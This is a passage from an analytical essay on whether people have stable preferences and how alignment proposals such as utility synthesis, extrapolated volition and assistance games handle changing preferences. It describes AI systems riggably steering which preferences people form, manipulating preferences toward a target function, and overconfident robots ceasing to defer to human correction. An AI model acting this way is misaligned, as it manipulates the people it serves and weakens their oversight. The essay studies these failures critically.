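If participants were persuaded mostly by facts, many may have changed their beliefs and not their values. Expected utility depends on both. A voter who cares only about keeping rents low will turn against a rent cap if an AI convinces her that it would raise rents. Her ranking of policies has reversed, but the utility she assigns to low rents has not changed. A single utility function could describe her both before and after she changes her mind, but it would have to be defined over outcomes rather than policies.

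When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had gone. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that even a written message can have some immediate effect (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*).

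AI systems can also change what people do. In another experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave away.

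People can change their behaviour without changing their preferences. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the other experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Many of the new signatories were therefore probably acting on a preference they already held, though someone who saw only the signatures might conclude that the AI had created it.

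There is less evidence that AI systems change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then discussed four of these cases with each participant and tried to shift the ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants rated this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

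Those are changes in judgements about particular cases, and the participants' views on punishment didn't shift consistently with them. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed, but they had started near the middle on average, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. A larger study in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

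A conversation can also affect how people hold their opinions. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one may be wrong. Those who had a reflective conversation with an AI scored moderately higher than a control group, and the difference was the same two weeks later. Intellectual humility is a disposition, not a ranking of options, but people who become readier to doubt their preferences may also become readier to revise them.

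These experiments mostly involved one or a few short conversations with paid participants. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might return to their old opinions between conversations, or the next conversation might come too soon for that to happen. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and it is the most important question for the therapy chatbot and Alice's assistant.

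### Noise or construction

These findings may mean that people have stable preferences but report them with noise. The steadiness of basic values, the reanalysis of Tversky's experiment and the modest size of the Dutch participants' mistakes all support this reading. The fading of AI persuasion also fits it if people drift back to opinions they held all along, but they may also have forgotten the arguments or heard different ones since.

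If this reading is right, fitting one function to a person is mainly a statistical problem. Suppose a person's answers match their real preference 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then the majority of nine answers will be right more than 99% of the time. Designers would need a decent model of the errors, a lot of questions, and occasional checks on whether the person's preferences had changed.

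The rival interpretation is that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals are the best evidence for this, because noise alone doesn't explain why the errors go in one direction. Strandberg's experiments also show that answering can create a preference that persists afterward. On this interpretation, the same procedure produces all nine answers to a question. Asking more often would give a better estimate of how the person responds to that procedure, but there might be no further fact about whether they prefer the safe bet.

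Designers could still fit a utility function, but they would have to decide which way of asking should count, and that is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. They couldn't safely leave this decision to the AI, because if people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, an AI that picks the question can pick which preference it has to satisfy.

Each reading is probably right about some preferences. People are likely to have settled preferences about choices they make often and whose results they experience, such as what to have for breakfast, and to improvise when they have to price an unfamiliar gamble or decide who gets a kidney. Kanwal and Tran report a similar pattern in research on how making a choice changes later preferences, with the largest changes when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

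This complicates a plan to give a powerful AI one utility function per person, because such an AI would offer people many options they had never faced. Their basic values would still apply and would probably be fairly stable, but those values rarely settle a particular decision. Two people who both put benevolence first can disagree about whether to leave a job to care for a parent, and one person can give different answers in different weeks. A function that included only the stable values would not settle such a choice, while a more detailed one would have to include answers that might have been different if the person had been asked in another way.

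## Whether people have stable higher-order preferences

When a person wants different things in different weeks, designers could ask her which of those preferences she would rather have an AI act on. Her answer expresses a *higher-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. If people have stable higher-order preferences, designers might be able to build a stable utility function from them, even though the underlying preferences change.

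### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike other animals, can want to have certain desires or be rid of them. He described two drug addicts. One wants not to act on his craving, and feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, and Frankfurt called him a *wanton*. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving so that he understands his patients better, without wanting to take the drug.

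Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher and decision theorist, restated the idea in terms of preferences in 1974. Let $S$ be smoking and $A$ abstaining. A reluctant smoker has the preferences

$$S \succ A \quad\text{and}\quad (A \succ S) \succ (S \succ A).$$

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining, but also prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first ranks two acts and the second ranks two states of mind. Not every theory of preference can represent the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining" is a proposition. Economists commonly model preferences as rankings of bundles of goods, so their models have no way to rank one preference above another.

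In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen considered *meta-rankings*, which rank whole sets of preferences. Someone might rank the preferences she acts on above purely selfish ones, and the preferences she thinks she ought to have above both. Sen expected many meta-rankings to be incomplete, which would leave some conflicts between preferences unsettled.

Higher-order preferences are a natural way to settle conflicts between lower ones, and some proposals for AI use them this way. Armstrong's research agenda starts from simple preferences that people express in particular contexts. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the agenda as sorting these preferences by level and combining them from the top down, where each level can change how the next is combined. The same idea appears in medical ethics. Some ethicists want to use an algorithm to predict which treatment an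 unconscious patient would choose. Mainz argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that higher-order preferences give a reason against this, though perhaps not a decisive one. For example, a patient might want her husband to decide for her even if the algorithm would predict her wishes more accurately.

A higher-order preference can stay stable while the preferences below it change. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, an online post, describes somebody who likes apples during the week and oranges at weekends, and whose higher-order preference is to "follow my different tastes at different times". A utility function built from that preference could stay the same for life while letting the person change. This is probably the most promising way to get a stable function without causing lock-in. But it requires people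 to have higher-order preferences that are definite enough to use and that an AI can't easily change.

### One more year

Armstrong's *Humans are not agents* gives a case in which a person's higher-order preferences may not be stable. A hypothetical woman called Martha has a long-term preference not to live beyond a hundred. She also wants to be alive next year, and we can predict that she will want the same thing every year for as long as she lives. If we extend this short-term preference through all those years, she wants to live forever, which conflicts with her long-term preference.

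Several commenters on the post denied that this is a contradiction. One pointed out that at sixty Martha can consistently want to reach sixty-one and want to die by a hundred. Her preferences conflict across time only when she turns a hundred and wants to reach a hundred and one. If that will happen, she has a reason at sixty to influence her older self to follow the original plan.

Others thought that people like Martha just express themselves badly. When people say they don't want to live past a hundred, they may be assuming they'd be ill and confused by then. If so, better information about her future health would remove the conflict without any appeal to higher-order preferences. But one commenter recalled at least ten healthy, happy people of about eighty who felt they had basically lived long enough. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that good health wouldn't change everyone's mind.

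A third objection was that Martha won't go on wanting another year forever. If she has a 5% chance each year of losing the wish, the chance that she still has it after fifty years is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. This is true but doesn't help much, because the conflict already exists on her hundredth birthday.

We could resolve the conflict by asking Martha which preference she wants to prevail. Armstrong worries that she may not have decided, and that her answer will depend on how somebody frames the question. In his story, an AI that arranges her diary has to introduce her to one of two philosophers: R. T. Long, who advises people to follow their long-term preferences, or Paul Kurtz, who advises them to pay attention to their short-term ones. She will argue with whichever one she meets first, accept his advice, and never change her mind.

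Whoever decides which philosopher Martha meets first chooses her higher-order preference. If the AI will later have to satisfy that preference, its learning process is riggable, because it can send her to the philosopher whose advice is easier to carry out. The AI can't avoid the problem by staying neutral, since in the story she has to meet one of them. Armstrong suggests modelling her as having a mixture of both sets of preferences, conditional on whom she meets first. This describes her accurately but doesn't help the AI decide which meeting to arrange.

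Even the wording of the question can favour one side. Armstrong gives "my long term needs take precedence over my short term desires" as an example of a higher-order preference, and points out that calling one a need and the other a desire already expresses such a preference. We could equally ask Martha whether her actual wish to go on living should take precedence over an opinion she formed about old age when she was forty.

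A milder version of this story happens with ordinary choices. In *Preference Change Through Choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) describe *coherent arbitrariness*, in which an arbitrary starting point, such as the social security digits that affected what people would pay for wine, can influence a series of later decisions. Anyone who saw only the later decisions would find a stable pattern and might well mistake it for a settled preference. Similarly, Martha's firmness after meeting Long is not evidence that she would have agreed with him if she had met Kurtz first.

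### Two levels or dozens

One reader asked why we can't keep appealing to higher levels of preference. The reader suggested telling Martha that her view depends on which philosopher she met, or showing her how she'd react to them in each order, to see whether she reaches a new judgement. The reader admitted the method seems to rely on simulating people and is far from fully general.

The answer was that most humans don't have higher-order preferences beyond "two levels max". When the reader said this didn't match their own experience, somebody replied that it matches the way many people respond to unexpected tensions in their values, such as between believing that markets solve everything and worrying about global warming. People who can't ignore the tension or explain it away often decide by feeling and social influence far more than by any principle for resolving it.

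A literal limit of two levels is probably too strict. Beth wants cake, wishes she didn't, and might also wish she were less hard on herself about it, which is an ordinary third-level preference. But that preference is vague and doesn't determine whether an AI should hide the cake tin. The objection needs only the weaker claim that people's higher-order preferences usually become sparse and unclear before they settle the conflict.

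Appealing to a further level works if Martha's answer there doesn't depend on who explains the situation to her. Suppose she learns that the other philosopher would have persuaded her just as easily. She might stand by her conclusion, since everyone has to learn their views from somebody, or she might decide to distrust both philosophers. If her response depends on whether Long or Kurtz tells her, the AI still controls the outcome, one level higher up. Going up more levels may never reach one where the order of events doesn't matter, and the few-levels objection suggests that she will run out of preferences first.

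Showing people the influences in every order is a better test, at least when there are few of them. Two philosophers can be presented in two orders, but ten can be presented in $10!$, or 3,628,800, which is why the reader's proposal calls for simulation. The results may also vary between orders. If Martha sides with Long in 60% of them, somebody has to decide whether a majority is enough, and she may have no view about that. An AI would have a much better reason to act on preferences that are the same in every order. The method identifies those, but it doesn't help with the order-dependent preferences Armstrong was worried about.

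Another commenter said that one can always keep asking "why" through dozens of layers, though the causes multiply and sometimes run in a circle. The only final cause this commenter could think of was the will to live. That makes it hard to use as a way to settle Martha's conflict, since her will to live is one of the two sides.

The sceptical side then conceded that people have many layers in that sense, but explained that its claim was about *articulated* meta-preferences that explain lower-level ones. This distinction is useful. Martha may want another year because her granddaughter is graduating, and care about the graduation because she loves her granddaughter. She could give many more reasons like these without ranking her wish to live against her wish to die by the age of a hundred, which a higher-order preference would have to do.

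The line between the two isn't sharp. *Simple and composite partial preferences*, another online post, treats the reasoning that connects several simple preferences as a partial meta-preference. On that broad definition, anyone who weighs one consideration against another has higher-order preferences. But an AI would have to extract them from how the person reasons, and the experiments on choice blindness showed that people can give fluent reasons for answers they never gave.

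Another suggestion in the discussion was to extrapolate Martha's philosophical abilities instead of her preferences, and let a wiser version of her decide what to do with her preferences. Its author hoped this would give a definite answer, because many philosophical problems seem to have correct solutions. The reply was that this appears true of problems about rationality but not about values. A related idea underlies coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

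### Why the higher level should win

Suppose Martha has a clear, stable higher-order preference. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why such a preference should have any special authority. A desire about desires is still a desire, so it just adds another competing desire to the conflict. Its level is irrelevant if the strongest desire should win, and Frankfurt's definitions don't explain why the highest should win instead.

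Watson's objection matters in practice because some higher-order preferences are worse guides than the desires they oppose. Someone with an eating disorder may be hungry and wish she weren't, and a man who grew up in a strict sect may wish he didn't enjoy music. An AI that always sided with higher-order preferences would help her starve and help him avoid concerts.

Frankfurt had anticipated part of this. He held that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with one of their desires, after which questions about still higher levels no longer arise. In 1987 he compared this to checking a sum, where it isn't arbitrary to stop once we are confident that further checks would give the same answer. The comparison is good for many decisions, but two people who check a sum carefully should get the same answer, while Martha's answer depends on which philosopher she meets. After talking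 to Long, she can be sure that any amount of further reflection would confirm his advice, and after talking to Kurtz she can be just as sure of the opposite.

Watson himself thought that what matters is what a person values, meaning what she judges worth doing. He noted that people deciding what to do mostly ask which action is best, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to act on. On this view, Beth's vow seems to have more authority than her craving because she thinks she has good reason to give up cake, and whether her desire is higher-order has little to do with it. But a philosopher can change what Martha judges worth doing as easily as he can change her higher-order preferences, so Watson's view doesn't make her any easier for an AI to serve.

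Designers who let higher-order preferences override lower-order ones are therefore making another normative assumption. This may often be sensible, because people tend to form higher-order preferences after some thought. In that case, the preferences deserve weight because of that thought, so designers should check whether people did the thinking.

### Letting an axiom choose

Economists can measure one kind of higher-order preference, the wish for one's choices to follow certain principles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) presented 110 people, mostly students, with six principles from decision theory, including transitivity and independence. For each principle, participants could let it determine their choice between gambles or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They then chose between gambles in 33 problems that the researchers had picked because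 people often violate the principles in them. Finally, they saw each of their violations beside the principle they had endorsed, and could change their choices, withdraw their endorsement, do both, or do neither.

One of the principles is that if you pick an option from three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Suppose a woman endorses this, and then picks a 20% chance of \$10 over a 40% chance of \$6 and a 20% chance of \$7. Later, with the \$7 gamble removed, she picks the 40% chance of \$6 over the 20% chance of \$10. The researchers would show her both choices and explain that following the principle would have led to a different choice.

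Between 82% and 90% of participants endorsed each principle. When their choices had broken a principle they endorsed, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and dropped the principle in only 13%. This looks like good evidence that many people have higher-order preferences and will correct their choices to match. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the reverse of each principle, such as a rule that preferences should run in a circle. Participants accepted only about a tenth of these.

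But in 37% of cases people kept both the principle and the choices that broke it, even with both side by side on the screen. Endorsing a principle also didn't make people more likely to follow it. People who endorsed one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a shorter online experiment, people who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the principle, which isn't what we'd expect if careful thought were behind the revisions.

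In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. They then showed the students where their choices violated expected-utility axioms and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms. The procedure assumes that reconsidered choices are a better guide to people's preferences than their first choices, which is reasonable if reconsidering corrects a misunderstanding. But showing people an inconsistency also suggests to them that they should fix it. Benjamin and colleagues had a similar concern that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment might push people to endorse the axioms.

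Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment to remove such pressure. They left out the absurd rules, which may have made the real ones look good by comparison. They let participants review all their decisions about a principle together, including those that had followed it. They also used gambles where people might have a reason to violate a principle. In this example, one draw decides the result of both gambles.

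| Chance of each result | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. One of the principles therefore requires people to take the first. But anyone who takes it and gets the result in the last column wins nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret may prefer the second gamble and stand by the choice.

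With these changes, support for the principles was lower and more uneven. Of 237 participants, 83% endorsed the principle that favours the first gamble, and 68% endorsed transitivity. Only 40% endorsed *branch independence*, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. Under this principle, if two gambles offer the same prize with the same probability, replacing that prize in both shouldn't change which gamble a person prefers. About a quarter of the response patterns were violations with a clear interpretation. Herweg and colleagues classified 70% of these as intentional, because the participant kept violating the principle and didn't endorse it in the end. They classified the other 30% as mistakes, because the participant had corrected them.

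The 70% may be too high. A participant who first declined a principle, then broke it, and then changed nothing would count as violating it intentionally, even if she was bored or preferred to make her own decisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people who agree with a principle may still decline it if they expect to follow it anyway. So the first design probably overstates people's commitment to the principles, and the second may well understate it.

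The two studies used different students, gambles and explanations, so we can't attribute the fall from 82% to 40% to any one change. But the fall is roughly what we would expect if Armstrong's worry is right. Few people have a view about branch independence before an experimenter describes it to them, and the description seems to influence their view a good deal. Transitivity is easier to grasp, and a clear majority endorsed it in both experiments.

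### Tying one's own hands

People also show something like a higher-order preference when they restrict their own future choices. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that deters or prevents people from later doing what they now want to avoid. For instance, Beth could give her friend the key to the cake tin.

Take-up of such devices is modest. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported in 2006 that 28% of customers offered a savings account by a Philippine bank accepted it, although it locked up their money until a date or target they had chosen and paid no extra interest. In 2010 Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported that only 11% of smokers signed up when offered an account whose savings they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Many of the others may also have wished to stop wanting cigarettes, but doubted that the account would help or feared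 losing their money.

Signing up isn't clear evidence of a higher-order preference either. A smoker may simply want not to smoke next spring, which is a preference about what he does rather than what he wants. Some people may also sign without thinking much about it. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members two kinds of contract, one that penalised them for going too rarely and one that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. It's hard to explain both choices with a single higher-order preference.

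Surveys about personality are more encouraging. Erica Baranski and colleagues (2021) asked more than 13,000 students in 56 countries and regions whether they were trying to change their personalities, and about 60% said yes. Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) found that people wanted to change morally important traits, such as honesty and compassion, less than traits such as anxiety and productiveness.

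A wish to change oneself, such as to be less anxious, isn't always a preference about preferences. A shy man who wants to enjoy parties wants a new preference, but one who wants his hands to stop shaking doesn't. Even the wish to enjoy parties doesn't settle most of the conflicts between a man's preferences. It gives an AI a reason to encourage him to go out on Friday, but no basis for deciding how much his job should matter compared with his children.

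### Months later and under pressure

None of this evidence shows whether higher-order preferences last. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions took about an hour and those of Herweg and colleagues about ninety minutes, so a participant's endorsement of transitivity had to last only until the end of the session. A commitment device can hold a person to a decision for months, even if they no longer agree with it. To measure stability, researchers would need to ask the same people the same higher-order questions weeks and years apart, often enough to distinguish change from noise, as Keswani and colleagues did with questions about kidney allocation.

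There is even less evidence about whether persuasion changes higher-order preferences. The large experiments with AI systems measured donations, signatures and opinions about policies. An AI that argued with a voter about rent control might not change her higher-order preferences, while one that argued about whether she should trust her gut feelings might change how she resolves many later conflicts between her preferences. Higher-order preferences might be harder to change than opinions about rent control because people connect them with who they are, or easier because people have rarely thought about them and have few arguments ready.

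Researchers could test Armstrong's story by recruiting people with a real conflict between a long-term and a short-term preference, and randomly choosing which of two advisers each person meets first. After meeting both advisers, everyone would say which preference they want to prevail, then answer again six months later. Before the second answer, half of them would learn how people who met the advisers in the opposite order had decided. If the two order groups still disagreed after six months, the order of the meetings would have given people lasting higher-order preferences that they might not otherwise have had. If learning about the other group's decisions led them to agree, the appeal to a further level would have worked, at least for that conflict.

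## Proposals for aligning AI with people whose preferences change

Nobody has yet run that experiment on conflicts like Martha's. If it showed that the first adviser usually wins, the result would weaken the case for Armstrong's proposal more than for most other proposals for aligning AI, because his uses higher-order preferences to decide how much each ordinary preference should count.

### Building one function from partial preferences

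In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function, $U_H$. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI does most of the inference about what someone wants, and people supply the assumptions and the rules for combining the results. Armstrong estimated a somewhat over 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful elsewhere.

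He starts from *partial preferences*. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor", and it exists within the mental model a person uses to make the comparison. The method has roughly four stages:

1. Collect the partial preferences that the person has, or would have in a slightly different situation. A man who would have wanted sushi if he had walked past the restaurant has a preference that counts. Preferences that arise only in unreasonable situations don't count, since drugs or brain surgery could make people endorse almost anything.
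2. Group similar preferences and extend each group so that it ranks whole possible worlds.
3. Weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and let higher-order preferences raise or lower the weights.
4. Combine everything into $U_H$, with some room for the person's preferences about the method to change the method.

The procedure also separates what someone wants from mistaken beliefs about how to get it. Suppose a man wants to date a particular woman because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The AI would include his wishes for happiness and respect in $U_H$, and it would steer him away from the woman if he was deluded about her.

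To see how two preferences might combine, suppose Nina has received a £10,000 bonus and wants to be both rich and generous. She can keep the money, give away half, or give away all of it. On a scale from 0 to 10, these options score 10, 5 and 0 for wealth and 0, 5 and 10 for generosity. Her wish for wealth is stronger, so it gets a weight of 0.6 and generosity gets 0.4. Nina also has a higher-order preference to care less about money.

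| How the method combines her preferences | Keep it all | Give half | Give it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weighted scores | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Add them after halving the weight on wealth | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Take the lower of the two weighted scores | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under simple addition, Nina should keep everything. If her higher-order preference halves the weight on wealth, she should give everything away. But if it cuts that weight by only a fifth, to 0.48, keeping the money still scores higher, by 4.8 to 4. Nina has never considered how large the cut should be, yet the answer changes once it exceeds a third.

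Taking the lower score favours giving half, because an option can't make up for failing one preference by doing well on the other. Armstrong proposes a smoothed version of this rule for preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, and adding the scores for most others. Nina might have a view about which rule suits her, but somebody has to decide how strong that view must be to override the default, and Armstrong admits such choices are somewhat arbitrary.

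To deal with unstable preferences, Armstrong builds $U_H$ from a person's preferences at one time, or over a short interval, and then keeps it fixed. He thinks contradictory preferences will drift under pressure anyway, and that it is better to start with an adequate function than to hope the drift ends somewhere good. This risks locking in the person's current preferences unless she has a higher-order preference that lets her tastes develop. If people have only a few vague higher-order preferences, as the few-levels objection suggests, the designer's defaults will largely have to determine how their tastes can develop.

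One commenter worried instead that many people have terrible higher-order preferences, and that the method would lock in their consequences before anyone understood how to reason well about values. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences. He also said he was aiming for an adequate outcome, because he doubts that a single best one exists. For example, an AI that ended all human contact because relationships sometimes hurt would be making a mistake we can easily recognise, so he expects a clever AI with even a rough version of $U_H$ to avoid it.

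That is a reasonable answer to worries about obvious disasters. It is less helpful to Nina, who may find all three results adequate but would care a lot which one she got. She couldn't appeal to her real utility function either. As another commenter pointed out, $U_H$ exists in the AI's model of a person and not in the person, so once designers have chosen a method, they have nothing else to check the result against.

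Armstrong also suggested that if we were confident $U_H$ was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards $U_H$. He expected people to rebel when a machine told them what their true preferences were. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI even less. The suggestion was tentative, but it conflicts with Armstrong's reason for wanting a stable function.

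### What people would want after more thought

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, relies on much larger hypothetical changes to people than Armstrong's does. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave Fred box B would be doing what he would have asked for if he had known this, rather than what he said. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

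The AI would predict how people's wishes might develop under these conditions. It would act on those extrapolated wishes where it was confident in its predictions and the wishes agreed, and mostly not intervene where they diverged. Yudkowsky intended this as a starting procedure that the extrapolated people could choose to replace.

This proposal handles instability better than $U_H$ in one respect, because it uses a person's present preferences only as a starting point. A bad mood on Friday should make little difference to what someone would want after years of thought. The target could also be uninfluenceable, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, if the AI had to predict what people would have concluded had it never been turned on.

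But the result may depend on the order in which the imagined people hear the arguments. The order in which they learn facts needn't matter. Suppose Martha is estimating the odds that she would be healthy at a hundred, and she starts at even odds. One piece of evidence triples the odds and another halves them, so she ends at $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$ to 1 whichever she hears first.

The effect of persuasion can instead depend on the order of the conversations. Let $x$ measure how far Martha sides with her long-term preference not to live past a hundred, from 0 to 1, and start at 0.5. Suppose Long always moves her halfway to 1 and Kurtz always moves her halfway to 0. If she meets Long first and then Kurtz, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In the opposite order, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Letting her reflect for longer doesn't help, because if the two philosophers keep taking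 turns, she settles into a cycle between 2/3 after each meeting with Long and 1/3 after each with Kurtz, so her final view still depends on who spoke last.

A defender can reply that the AI is supposed to act only where the different courses of reflection agree. This protects Martha from an arbitrary answer, but it leaves her question unanswered. The AI would have little to act on if most important questions turned out like hers, and we don't know whether they would.

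Good reflection may also have standards of its own, and people who met them might stop swinging back and forth. The commenter who worried about terrible higher-order preferences saw a small chance that philosophers will find a method that seems clearly right to most of them, as happened with mathematics and science. That would help with reasoning, but Tan and colleagues point out that some changes of value don't make anyone better informed, such as when a person practises an art to appreciate it more or adopts a new way of life. In such cases, more knowledge won't show which version of the person to extrapolate, so the designers would have to choose.

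Armstrong leaves most of this out of his own method. He thinks the situations Yudkowsky imagines are too far from ordinary life to reveal what people want now. But if someone actually wishes her preferences were more like her extrapolated ones, his method can count that wish.

### An assistant that doesn't know what you want

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues took an approach that doesn't need a complete utility function at the start. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists Russell's three principles for such a robot: its only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of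 information about them is human behaviour.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot in Beth's kitchen thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the cake tin hidden. Hiding it is worth 10 if she does and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot expects $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ from hiding the tin without asking. If it proposes the idea and lets Beth switch it off, she'll allow the plan when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −10. Deferring to her is therefore worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of an action,

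$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is the value of deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. If the robot were certain about $U$, the two sides would be equal and it would gain nothing by deferring.

People make mistakes. If Beth gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$, which is better than acting alone only when $e$ is below 0.4. Suppose the robot watches her for a month and becomes 95% sure that she wants the tin hidden. Acting alone is then worth 9 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10e$, so the robot will defer only if she errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that becomes too confident about what a fallible person wants will stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for robots that learn from people's choices. If the person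 is only boundedly rational, the robot can't be relied on to stay under her supervision unless it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function, rather than keeping only a single best guess.

The standard game assumes that Beth's reward function is fixed. Suppose the robot learned it at breakfast, when she wanted the tin hidden, but in the evening she tells it to leave the tin alone. If the robot still serves her breakfast preferences, it will treat her evening answers as errors. Once it expects her to be wrong more than 40% of the time, it will hide the tin without asking, even if it is no more certain than it was at the start. This is another case of lock-in, in which the robot no longer has a reason to defer to Beth because she changed her mind.

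We could define the robot's goal as whatever Beth wants at the time. Then it should respect her evening answer and keep asking, because her preferences may have changed since it last checked. If there is a 10% chance each week that she has changed her mind, a robot that was certain last week can be only 90% sure now. This uncertainty gives the robot a reason to act on her answer, but doesn't stop it from influencing that answer. If it can reliably talk her into wanting the tin hidden, doing so and then hiding it is worth 10, whereas asking her neutrally is worth 6.

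A partial solution is to assume that Beth has fixed preferences that she is still discovering. She might eat less cake and find that she doesn't miss it, and the robot could help her learn this. Tan and colleagues accept this approach for changes that come from learning, but not for changes in what a person values once she is fully informed.

Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to people with incomplete preferences. They prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look boundedly rational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything. If a robot makes the ice cream customer choose between mint and pistachio every day, for example, her choices will vary, and the robot may then defer to her less, even though she has made no mistake. Developers collecting preference data for language models also force choices when they show people two answers and require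 them to pick the better one.

Letting her report that she can't compare the options removes this false evidence of irrationality. It should also help with some apparent changes of preference, since a customer who picks mint on Monday and pistachio on Tuesday may have the same preferences on both days. Such reports don't help with Beth, who has a definite preference in the morning and the opposite one at night.

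Benavoli and colleagues also give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the robot's tasks, much as agents that don't satisfy the continuity axiom can put avoiding a catastrophe first. No amount of success at its tasks can then justify ignoring the off switch. This fixed rule protects Beth's ability to stop the robot, whatever else she comes to want. But a robot could obey the rule perfectly and still change her preferences so that she likes everything else it does more.

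### Leaving some options unranked

In 2018 Peter Eckersley argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. He relied on results from population ethics, where philosophers have shown that no single ranking can satisfy certain very plausible judgements all at once. The following case, adapted from Parfit, has the same structure.

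| World | Who lives there | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at level 10 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at level 10, and 10 more at level 4 | 140 |
| B | 20 people at level 8 | 160 |

Many people judge that A+ is better than A, since the extra people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has more wellbeing in total. But many also judge that A is better than B, because everyone in A has an excellent life. These judgements form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy all of them.

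Eckersley proposed two ways for an AI to respond. It could use a partial ordering, which leaves some worlds unranked, or it could spread its confidence over several complete orderings. For example, it could give one third each to the rankings

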